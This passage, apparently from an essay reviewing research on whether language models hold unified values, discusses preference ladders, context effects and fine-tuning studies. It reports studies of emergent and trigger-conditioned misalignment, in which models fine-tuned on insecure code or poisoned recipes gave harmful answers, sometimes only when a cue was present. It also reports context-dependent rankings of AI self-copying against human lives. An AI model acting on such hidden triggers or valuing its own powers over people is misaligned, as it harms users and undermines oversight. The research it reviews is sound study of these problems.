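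Reasoning makes the calculation even harder. Small numerical differences early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different argument later, so repeated trials may vary more with reasoning on than off. If so, the strict test is harder for reasoning models to pass, and the true improvement may be larger than the gains in the table.

Because their main test could be seen as too strict, Ajayi and colleagues add more lenient measures. One fits a steadily rising or falling curve to the seven win rates, and this curve explains 93 percent of their variation on average. Another, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, finds a statistically significant upward trend in the individual choices behind 77.2 percent of the curves.

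The third is a prediction test. For each ladder, the researchers fit a formula to 80 percent of the pairs of rung and alternative, then use it to predict choices in the remaining 20 percent. In the formula, the log-odds of choosing the rung depend on its height and on a constant for each alternative, since some alternatives are harder to beat than others. Given one random trial in which the rung was chosen and one in which it was not, the formula assigns the rung a higher probability in the first trial 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when the rung labels are shuffled. After a correction for the large number of tests, rung height improves prediction in 95.1 percent of cases.

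These measures show that models respond to the height of the rung, but not that the dips are more than noise. A coherent but noisy chooser would also produce a good fit, reliable trends and accurate predictions while failing the strict test. The trend test also exaggerates its confidence because it treats ten copies of one answer as ten pieces of evidence. The prediction test avoids this problem because the researchers shuffle whole sets of 20 trials at once. Ajayi and colleagues define two other measures that would address noise more directly, but report no results for either. One resamples the choices to see how often a curve rises throughout, and the other counts only dips too large to be explained by sampling error.

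A dip also doesn't always mean that the language model's preferences form a cycle. If it chooses rung 4 over the alligator 90 percent of the time and rung 5 over the alligator 80 percent of the time, the curve fails to rise steadily, but the language model still usually prefers both rungs to the alligator. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows such a dip within a single ordering, provided that the utility of the higher rung is more variable. Only a fall from above 50 percent to below it gives a cycle, in which the language model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to the alligator, and the alligator to rung 5. A person with no settled view on how ten minutes of joy compares with an alligator's life might also choose differently at neighbouring rungs without having firm preferences that contradict each other.

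The strict test is also too lenient, since a flat curve passes. A model that always saves the alligator has seven win rates of 0 and a perfect curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which got the highest strict score, has notably flat curves. Reasoning seems to raise strict scores partly by flattening curves, because the share of curves with an upward trend in the table fell in all six models, including the five whose strict scores rose. Buchanan and Foster found something similar in four small models, where reasoning generally made choices more deterministic while the bias towards one position in the menu often grew or reversed. If reasoning leads a model to conclude that a life outweighs ten minutes of any feeling, its curve becomes flat and passes. That view is coherent, but the model's choices then give no evidence of how it weighs different intensities of happiness.

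Prediction accuracy, by contrast, rose with reasoning in all six models. But more decisive choices are easier to predict whatever causes them, so the margin over shuffled labels is a fairer comparison. That margin grew in four models and shrank in two. Together, the ladder results suggest that some of the inconsistency in quick choices goes away when models reason, though the strict test can't measure the amount well.

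### Errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reported in January that models' failures become more incoherent the longer the models reason. This seems to contradict the ladder study, but the word "incoherent" has a different meaning here. The researchers ask a model the same question at least 30 times, compare its answers with the correct one, and split the error into two parts:

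error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The version based on squared differences is simple to calculate. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 10 times, giving the right answer 6 times and one particular wrong answer 4 times. Its average answer is 0.6 for the right option and 0.4 for the wrong one. The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the variance is 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 0.48/(0.32 + 0.48), or 60 percent. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A model that gives the right answer 9 times in 10 and that wrong answer once scores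 90 percent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise as a model improves, because it describes only how the remaining errors are distributed.

RobertM (2026), in the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this technical definition differs from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure as a way to predict how very capable systems will fail, and stressed that it is separate from how consistent a model's successful attempts are.

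Error-incoherence is limited as a test of unified values mainly because it measures mistakes on tasks, not preferences. Bias is defined relative to a correct answer, and questions of preference, such as whether France has better vibes than Czechia, don't have one. A model could make scattered errors in physics while holding one firm ordering of outcomes, or make very consistent errors while its preferences change with every audience.

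Hägele and colleagues' study offers evidence about whether reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter attempts, with similar accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can, so the inconsistency may come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

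The result was different when the researchers increased the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Increasing the budget is the closer parallel to turning reasoning on in the ladder study, and the effect was in the same direction. An attempt may happen to run long because its reasoning has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget gives the model a chance to find and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think this correction probably explains the improvement, though the companies don't disclose how the budgets work.

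Larger models were not always more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. If the same holds for preferences, a capable model could have a clear ordering and still apply it inconsistently over a long chain of reasoning, so inconsistency that survives reasoning would not prove that the model has separate dispositions.

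One part of the study comes close to testing values. The researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, let the models answer freely, and converted the answers to numerical representations to measure how much their meaning varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, and across questions the variation increased with the length of the reasoning. However, the measure may pick up differences in wording as well as in attitude, and two answers can be worded differently but express the same attitude.

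### Writing a case and judging it

*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of reasoning on whether models apply the same principle when writing exchanges and when judging them. The study uses 158 written principles, on subjects such as physical safety and national harmony. For each principle, a model writes about 100 short exchanges between a user and an assistant, roughly half meant to comply with the principle and half meant to violate it. The researchers then clear the context and ask the same model whether each exchange complies. The consistency score is the share of exchanges where the verdict matches the original intention.

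Qwen3-Next-80B scored 98.91 percent in its Thinking version, which reasons before answering, and 71.04 percent in its Instruct version, which doesn't. Reasoning may help reconcile the two roles, but Thinking and Instruct are separately released models, and Wu and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate reasoning as the cause. Differences in training could account for some or all of the 28-point gap.

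The errors behind such scores also have little to do with values. In a blind audit of 200 disagreements from the benchmark, 82 percent arose because the model failed to write the kind of exchange the task called for, for example by writing a harmless one instead of a violation. Only 15 percent arose because the model misjudged a properly written exchange. If those proportions held for Qwen's Instruct version, wrong verdicts would account for about 4 of the 29 points it lost. On 710 deliberately ambiguous exchanges written by other models, the Instruct version judged slightly better than the Thinking version (94.23 versus 91.27 percent).

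The prompt also includes the principle both times, so a model can score well by following a rule it has just read, whether or not that rule reflects its own values. *VALCON* therefore suggests that reasoning models are better at applying an instruction across two tasks, but it doesn't test whether their answers in both come from a single ranking of outcomes.

### Uncovering a value or constructing one

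If reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent, a defender of unified values would say that it reveals an ordering the model already had but that quick answers obscured. Reasoning might instead construct a consistent answer on the spot. For example, a model asked to choose between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life may write that lives matter more than brief feelings and choose the alligator. If it makes this argument whenever it reasons about the question, its choices will be consistent, even if nothing in the model favoured the alligator beforehand.

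Ajayi and colleagues argue that reasoning uncovers coherence the model already has. If reasoning constructed coherence, they say, it should help most where models are least coherent, but it helped most where they were already fairly coherent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's strict score rose from 56 to 90 percent on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 percent on religion. The researchers suggest that training texts are largely consistent about life and species but conflict about religion, and that reasoning gives the model better access to whatever structure it has already learned.

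The argument has several weaknesses. GPT-5.4 Nano gained the most of the six models and started as the least coherent, which by the same logic favours construction. The evidence on religion comes from a single ladder with 30 curves, so a rise from 7 to 10 percent is one extra curve. More fundamentally, construction doesn't predict that the biggest gains will come where coherence is lowest. A model can build a consistent answer most easily when familiar arguments all support the same side, as they do for saving species, and will struggle when it has learned good arguments for both sides. Both accounts therefore predict the pattern that Ajayi and colleagues found.

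Some evidence suggests that models construct values as they write rather than express values they already have. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values that models express in short answers with those they express in long arguments. In pretrained models without alignment training, the two hardly correlate. If writing at length only expressed existing values more fully, the correlation should be much stronger. However, arguing for a position isn't the same as reasoning before a choice, and these models lacked the training that might give an assistant stable values.

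The exchange rates between lives moved much closer to 1 when the models reasoned first. The original rates already averaged out most random slips, so if quick answers had differed from reasoned ones only through random noise, the two sets of rates would have been about equal. Reasoning must therefore have changed the answers systematically. A defender of unified values can still call this change a correction, because the tone of a phrase might consistently mislead a model when it answers quickly. But the defender then needs an independent reason to think that the reasoned answers, rather than the quick ones, express the model's values.

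If reasoning uncovers values the model already has, its quick answers should predict its reasoned choices better than other models' quick answers do. To test this, researchers could average many of the model's quick answers over paraphrases and option orders, and use that average as the predictor. They would need options on which the models disagree, because capable models have similar utilities overall and any of them would otherwise predict the others fairly well.

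In another experiment, researchers could write the first sentence of the model's reasoning, making it about cost in one condition, fairness in a second and the number of people affected in a third. If the model already ranks these considerations, it should mostly reach the same choice from each opening once it has had time to think. If it constructs an answer from the considerations in front of it, its choice should favor the one raised in the opening. Human deliberation can also depend on where it starts, so the result would be a matter of degree, best judged against the model's performance on arithmetic problems with equally misleading openings.

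A constructed ordering could still amount to unified values if the model reasoned its way to the same ordering in every context. But its reasoning depends on the considerations present in each context. A model may start from cost when writing for investors and from suffering when writing for patients, and its reasoning may be consistent within each setting. The ladder study used the same bare questionnaire throughout, so its results can't show whether a model has a single ordering or a different one for each setting. Later experiments present the same choice in different settings and find that models' answers still differ, even though the models reason first.

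## Moving the same choice into a different context

Trhlik and colleagues kept the two options fixed and changed the piece of writing in which the model had to choose between them.

Each prompt presents a hypothetical choice, with a line above the options that specifies what the model is writing and a line below them that sets the task. In the Reddit context, the top line is "You are writing a Reddit post", and the task is to write a post that argues a position and declares which option the model prefers. The other contexts are a news article, a school essay and a vlog script. The neutral baseline has no top line, and the model has to write a comparison and declare a preference. The model can write up to 768 tokens before it commits to an answer, so it reasons while drafting the article or post.

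The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and Mistral Small 4. One experiment used the six questions about countries. Each model answered every question about each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries 40 times per context, 20 times in each order, for a total of 126,000 answers per model. The other experiment used 50 outcomes from the original utility study and collected 122,500 answers per model. The two experiments collected over 1.2 million answers in total.

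### Countries, paraphrases and temperature

The researchers dropped every decision that flipped when they swapped the order of the countries, leaving about 80 percent of the decisions. They then compared the contexts two at a time, counting each country's wins within every country pair in both contexts. They used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to combine the counts from all 105 country pairs and check whether the wins had shifted more than expected by chance. Ten pairs of contexts and six questions gave 60 comparisons per model. The shift was statistically significant in 37 percent of comparisons across the five models, and in 22 of 60 (also 37 percent) for Llama-3.3-70B.

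Any change to a prompt might change some answers, so the researchers ran two controls on Llama-3.3-70B. When they reworded the context and task lines, for instance by asking the model to "produce" a news article instead of "write" one, 3 of 30 comparisons (10 percent) shifted significantly. When they varied the temperature, 8 of 150 (5 percent) did. At the usual significance threshold, about 5 percent of comparisons would be significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect. If the comparisons were independent, at least 3 of 30 would be significant by chance about one time in five. Changing the context had a much larger effect than either control. On the four questions of taste, such as which country has better vibes, rankings correlated at about 0.98 between the two wordings and 0.92 between different contexts.

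The shifts also had a consistent direction. The researchers took the average rank of the eight countries from the Global South and subtracted the average rank of the seven from the Global North. A positive gap means that the model favours the North, and the largest possible gap is 7.5. These are the gaps for Llama-3.3-70B on the questions of taste:

| Context | Original wording | Reworded prompts |
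|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The vlog shift recurred with new wording, as expected if the models' dispositions are context-bound. Compared with their averages, all five models leaned further towards the South in vlogs and further towards the North in the neutral condition. The neutral questionnaire used in other studies is therefore also a context, and here its results were near one end of the range.

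However, a statistically significant shift can be very small. Claude's answers about life expectancy shifted significantly in 6 of 10 comparisons, but on 104 of the 105 pairs of countries, Claude picked the same country in every decision that survived the order check. All the movement came from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The percentages of significant comparisons therefore show that context matters but give little information about how much.

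The researchers also reran the country questions on Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning. Contexts then differed significantly in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22, although the range of the North–South gap narrowed from about 2 positions to 1.3. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the higher count to more consistent answers, which make shifts easier to detect. They also reran the utility experiment on Qwen, where contexts agreed more closely without reasoning than with it. If reasoning helped a model find one underlying ordering, it should have made the contexts agree more. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the version without reasoning also removed the instruction to write the article or post, which was half of what made the contexts different.

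### Fifty outcomes in five contexts

The 50 outcomes cover human life in seven world regions, animals, money, powers for AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context and fixed "no change" at zero in each.

The rankings from different contexts correlate at 0.96 on average. A defender of unified values can point to this number with some justice, since a model that took on wholly new values for each piece of writing could not produce it. But it leaves plenty of room for movement. Spearman's rank correlation, the measure used here, is

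ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the number of places an outcome moves between two rankings and n is the number of outcomes. With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 allows the squared moves to add up to about 833, or nearly 17 per outcome, which is the equivalent of every outcome moving four places. The correlation stays high because nuclear war is always near the bottom and a cure for Alzheimer's disease near the top.

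The results for individual outcomes, however, suggest that rankings depend on context. For 60.8 percent of outcomes, the rank changed significantly between at least one pair of contexts. This measure is generous because a significant change in any one of 10 pairs is enough for an outcome to count. Across all outcomes and pairs, 21.9 percent of comparisons showed a significant change.

| Domain | Average change in rank | Share of changes that were significant |
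|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival | 2.7 | 22% |
| Powers for AI systems | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Outcomes about animals, human life and the model's own survival shifted most in ranking between contexts, and safety testers care most about the last two. When Claude wrote a school essay, it ranked stopping an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where that death could occur. It did so for two regions when it wrote a vlog, and for none in the other three contexts. A safety team that tested Claude in only one of these contexts would be misled about the others.

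Exchange rates also varied between contexts. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one utility by the other in every context, ignored the sign, and compared the largest result with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. A context that only makes the model more decisive doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies all the utilities by the same factor. But 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, and the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Small changes in utilities near zero also produce huge ratios, since a move from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the exchange rate fourfold. And noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. The paraphrase and temperature controls covered only the country questions, so they don't show how much of this variation rewording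 alone would produce.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed significantly between contexts most often and Llama-3.1-8B least often, with 33 and 12 percent in the utility experiment and 33 and 15 of 60 comparisons on countries. Yet outcomes moved about as far on average in Llama-3.1-8B (2.7 places) as in Claude (2.6). Either noise hides real shifts in the smaller model, or it accounts for much of that model's movement. The difference between the models is clearer in their exchange rates, which changed by a median factor of 3.68 for Claude and 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. On this evidence, the more capable model is, if anything, less consistent across contexts, even though larger models gave more coherent answers within a single questionnaire.

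### The model's preference or the reader's?

The role-norm reading, that the model only adjusts to the user's apparent expectations, could still explain all these shifts. Trhlik and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds whatever the cause, since measurements from one context don't carry over to another. That is a fair reply for someone who audits models, but we need to know the cause to tell whether a model has unified values or context-bound dispositions.

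The prompts encourage that kind of adjustment. They ask the model to declare which option "you prefer" inside a piece of writing, where "you" could easily mean the author. This is clearest in a vlog script, where "I" refers to the user who will read it aloud. Vlogs also produced the largest shift in Llama-3.3-70B's country rankings. The North–South gap barely changed on the two factual questions, where a writer has less freedom to please an audience. This pattern is consistent with a model that adapts matters of taste to its readers, but also with one whose dispositions determine its answer only where facts don't settle it.

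An experimenter could separate these by asking three questions in the same context, each in a fresh conversation. The first is the original request to write the post and declare a preference. The second asks which option most readers of the post would choose. The third keeps the post in the prompt but asks which option the model itself would choose, leaving the post aside. In the table, the starting figures are from Claude, which chose France over Czechia about 62 percent of the time in plain questions and 25 percent in Reddit posts. The results for the other two questions are invented.

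| How often France wins in the Reddit context | In the post | Expected choice of readers | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified values behind a role norm | 25% | 25% | 62% |
| Context-bound disposition | 25% | 62% | 25% |
| Undecided | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the undecided case, the model's own choice has shifted and now matches its prediction of what readers would choose. The experimenter could then keep the Reddit format and vary the readers, with one post for people who love Paris and another for people who are tired of it. If the model's own choice changes with the readers, the shift comes from the audience rather than the Reddit format. If it stays at 25 percent for both groups, deference to readers is a poor explanation.

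People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, and a model's guess about readers might likewise reflect its own preference. It would be safer to ask real Reddit users, or people who know the forum, for the expected choice before running the model. The model's answer to "which would you choose yourself" is also limited, because it is only a self-report.

### How consistent are people?

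Research on people makes reversals between contexts less surprising. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, and found that a child's honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom rise above about 0.3, which is lower than we would expect if people had broad traits such as honesty that held across situations.

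Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one observation of behaviour is like one question in an exam. It contains so much chance that it can't be expected to predict another one, but an average over many occasions should do much better. The standard formula for this is

r(k) = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

where r is the correlation between two single occasions and r(k) the correlation between two averages of k occasions each. If r is 0.25, averages of 25 occasions correlate at 0.89. Both men could therefore be right about the same data. An average of 25 occasions would still correlate at only about 0.47 with what the person does on one further occasion, so a trait can be real and yet a poor guide to tomorrow afternoon. Mischel and Philip Peake also objected in 1982 that averaging mostly made people look more stable within one kind of situation, and did much less for consistency between different kinds.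 Asking a model the same question 20 times has the same limitation.

The 0.96 for models and the 0.3 for people measure different things, so they don't show that models are more consistent. The human studies measure whether children who are more honest than others in one setting are also more honest than others in another. The 0.96 compares outcomes within one model. A smaller experiment by Trhlik and colleagues is closer to the human studies. Nine models wrote 2,500 texts each across the same five contexts, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' rankings on each trait agreed only partly between contexts, with an average correlation that works out at about 0.58. That is low for scores averaged over 500 texts. But the models differed so little on these traits that small changes could reorder them, so the result is weak evidence of inconsistent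 character.

Mischel later proposed a different kind of consistency. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, he observed children at a summer camp over several weeks and recorded how they behaved in recurring situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average and still differ reliably, because one lashed out when children teased him and the other when adults warned him. Mischel and Shoda called such patterns "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles, and argued in 1995 that a stable profile is itself a sign of a stable personality.

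A model would have a stable profile if δ, the part of utility that context adds or takes away, were the same each time the context returned. Llama-3.3-70B's country rankings show something like this, since rewording the prompts barely changed the order of the five contexts. Such a model would be predictable if it had been tested in the kind of context where people use it. But the profile alone wouldn't show whether the model has separate dispositions or a single set of values that responds sensibly to different roles, as the lawyer's does. At the summer camp, each child had their own profile, whereas all five models shifted in the same direction in vlogs. When everyone in a library speaks quietly, the library explains it better than their personalities do. The models' common shift may likewise come from what people expect of vlogs, or from training data the models share.

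### Changing a behaviour by training

So far the researchers have only observed how choices vary. A stronger test is to change a preference in one context and check whether it also changes in others. Developers can do this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. If the model uses one ordering of preferences everywhere, changing it in news articles should also change it in Reddit posts, whereas if each context has its own disposition, the change should stay in news articles.

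In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. If the dispositions behind code and medical advice were separate, training on insecure code should not have changed the medical advice. In a control, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code was the same, but the models passed the standard tests afterwards. The wider change apparently came from the bad intention that the original examples implied.

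Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that the same kind of training can also produce behaviour that appears only with a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but to 25 percent when it was also instructed to format its answer as a Python string.

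Training on legitimate requests, the control condition, caused more misalignment than it had first seemed to. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions as material for a class, much as in the training examples, a GPT-4.1 model trained on those requests gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. GPT-4o hardly ever did.

These results fit neither simple picture, because the cue is narrow but the bad behaviour it triggers is broad. A model that learned to poison fish recipes also gave bad advice about money. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", whole characters that appear on cue. However, the models were trained to tell the two contexts apart, since nearly every example without the cue showed good behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a model can acquire context-bound dispositions, but not whether its ordinary preferences are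 built that way. The researchers point out that real training data also mix good and bad examples from different sources, so such cues could arise without anyone intending them.

How far a trained behaviour spreads seems to follow a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. Across models and training settings, the two rates lay close to a line:

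Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour on the new topic follows the behaviour on the old one. In a made-up example where α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on medicine 50 percent of the time will give it on home repairs 31 percent of the time. If the rate on medicine rises to 84 percent, the rate on repairs rises to 54 percent.

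Sycophancy was about as frequent on new topics as on the trained topic, as expected if training had changed something the model uses everywhere. Unsafe advice spread less completely. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when researchers trained only the first three layers of the network, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The spread therefore depends partly on the training method, so a single experiment can't show how unified the model was beforehand. For a model left out of the fitting, the formula also predicted unsafe behaviour less well than sycophancy. These tests changed only the topic. The model was always an assistant answering a user's question, so the tests can't distinguish unified values from a disposition that covers all such answers.

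Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether habits trained under one system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) carried over to others. They fine-tuned small versions of Qwen and Llama on four habits, such as mentioning goblins in every answer, under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 models. They measured how narrow each habit was by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Before training, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state as a default assistant. Habits stayed narrower when the training prompt moved the activations further from that state, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

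To explain this, the researchers propose that the model has a shared default character and local characters that build on it. Training near the default would change the shared character (μ in the earlier notation) and spread to other contexts, whereas training far from it would change a local character (δ) and stay there. To test this, they first trained a model to answer as it would by default under a "playful" system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy under that prompt. The gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6. But the gap also fell, to 16.9 points, when the preliminary training left the playful prompt almost as far from the default as before, so some of the effect comes from additional training of any kind.

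### Separating a value from its surface

Trained habits and flattery are not rankings of outcomes. Applying the causal test to a preference can also leave it unclear what the model has learned to prefer. Suppose researchers train a model to choose animal welfare over money in news articles, and the options about animals happen to use more formal language. If the model then makes similar choices in Reddit posts, it may have learned either to value animals or to prefer formal language.

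Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, gave a model a list of choices by an invented user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might always pick an AI service that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is fair and speaks informally. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the model whether the user would prefer a service that avoids harm and speaks informally or one that is fair and speaks formally. If the model predicts the first, it has generalized from the value rather than the style.

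Nine models followed the value only 30 percent of the time on average, and all nine did so less than half the time. Showing them 40 earlier choices instead of 5 made no real difference. The rate fell to 25 percent when the models reasoned before answering, and reached only 33 percent when they were told outright to go by the value. Following the style isn't strictly wrong, because the earlier choices fit the value and the style equally well, but the results show that the models pick up the style more readily.

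The benchmark tests how models learn a user's preferences from examples in the prompt, so its 30 percent figure doesn't measure the models' own values. Ashkinaze and colleagues did no fine-tuning, which they leave to future work, but the swap would suit the causal test well. Researchers could train a model on news articles in which the option that helps animals is always the formal one, then test it on news articles and Reddit posts with the styles swapped. If the model chose the option that helps animals in both, a preference for animal welfare would have spread from news articles to Reddit posts. If it chose that option only in news articles, the preference would be limited to news articles. If it chose the formal option in both, the training would have carried over to Reddit posts without changing the model's values.

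## Comparing what a model says it values with what it chooses

Researchers can also ask a model what it values and check whether its choices agree. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it said yes. They then described an autonomous car about to hit five pedestrians. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when that meant hitting one other person, but not when it meant hitting two. The general answer is a stated preference, while the choices about the car are revealed preferences, though hypothetical ones.

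In most studies of this kind, researchers ask the model which of two values or principles matters more in general, repeat this for many pairs, and compute a ranking. They then present scenarios in which the values conflict, compute a second ranking from the values the model's chosen actions express, and correlate the two rankings. The two parts should take place in separate conversations, because Gu and colleagues found that a model asked both in one chat often adjusts its later choices to fit its earlier answers.

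Gu and colleagues used 23 general questions and several scenarios for each. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle in the abstract and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

They count GPT-4.1's refusal to hit two people as a deviation from its stated principle. But a single ordering could produce all three of its answers. If causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one, hitting one person to save five is worth it (3 against 5), but hitting two is not (6 against 5). A general principle leaves out quantities like these, so a model can depart from its stated principle while still acting on the values behind it.

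### Why either result is weak evidence

A model may rank honesty above loyalty and then report a friend's fraud in a scenario without a single value producing both answers. The training data contain many statements that honesty matters and many stories in which the admirable character tells the truth, and the model could have learned to repeat each separately. Developers also publish principles for their models' behaviour, which may shape both kinds of answer.

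Disagreement between what a model says it values and what it chooses is just as hard to interpret. A man may sincerely say that he puts his family before his work and still stay late at the office every evening. He may consistently rank work first and be wrong about his own ranking. A model could make the same mistake, because much of what it has learned to say about itself comes from text about people and other machines. Its stated ranking would then predict its choices poorly, even if a single ranking guided all of them.

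Agreement between a model's stated values and its choices would be more informative if both differed from what its training text would suggest. An experimenter could learn more from disagreement by showing that the model describes itself accurately in other respects. Most experiments meet neither condition, but some narrow down the causes of disagreement.

### The same gap in people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested both the stated values and the choices of ten language models and of people. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. To measure stated values, they asked models and people to rate how much they resembled the people in 40 short descriptions. To measure choices, they took 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly requests for advice, and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing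 one of the ten values. This produced 15,000 questions, each offering a hypothetical choice among four actions.

In one post, a mother says her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The mother could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement about new partners, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family values they had agreed to uphold.

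The stated values and the scenario choices correlated at 0.32 in the models and 0.41 in the 47 people who passed the attention checks. A correlation this weak therefore doesn't set models apart from people. Treating 0.32 as proof that models have no values of their own would require explaining why 0.41 doesn't prove the same about the participants. The difference between the two correlations is also weak evidence, because each is calculated from only ten values. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.32 over ten points runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

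A failure to understand the values does not explain the gap. When told to pick the action that best expressed a given value, four of the models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value.

A more likely cause is that the actions differ in more than the values they express. Proposing a meeting is sensible advice for the mother whether one cares most about benevolence, security or tradition. If the actions written for some values tend to be better advice, anyone with good sense will choose them more often, whatever their priorities. That would explain why the ten models' scenario choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and why their average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the people.

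The similarity between models also limits what we can infer about self-knowledge from the 0.32. Since all ten models chose in nearly the same way, one model's questionnaire answers would predict another model's choices about as well as they predict its own. Individual people differed far more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 scenarios and people's choices were not very consistent. When the researchers repeated five scenarios with the options in a new order, people made the same choice only 69.4 percent of the time.

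The gap between what a model says it values and what it chooses can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. The models then chose between two hypothetical actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. The statement and the choice conflicted in only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model. But the study's main score, which can range from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o mini.

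The two results are compatible because the models agreed with most values. The score, known as F1, ignores the cases in which a model both endorsed a value and acted on it:

F1 = 2R / (2R + M)

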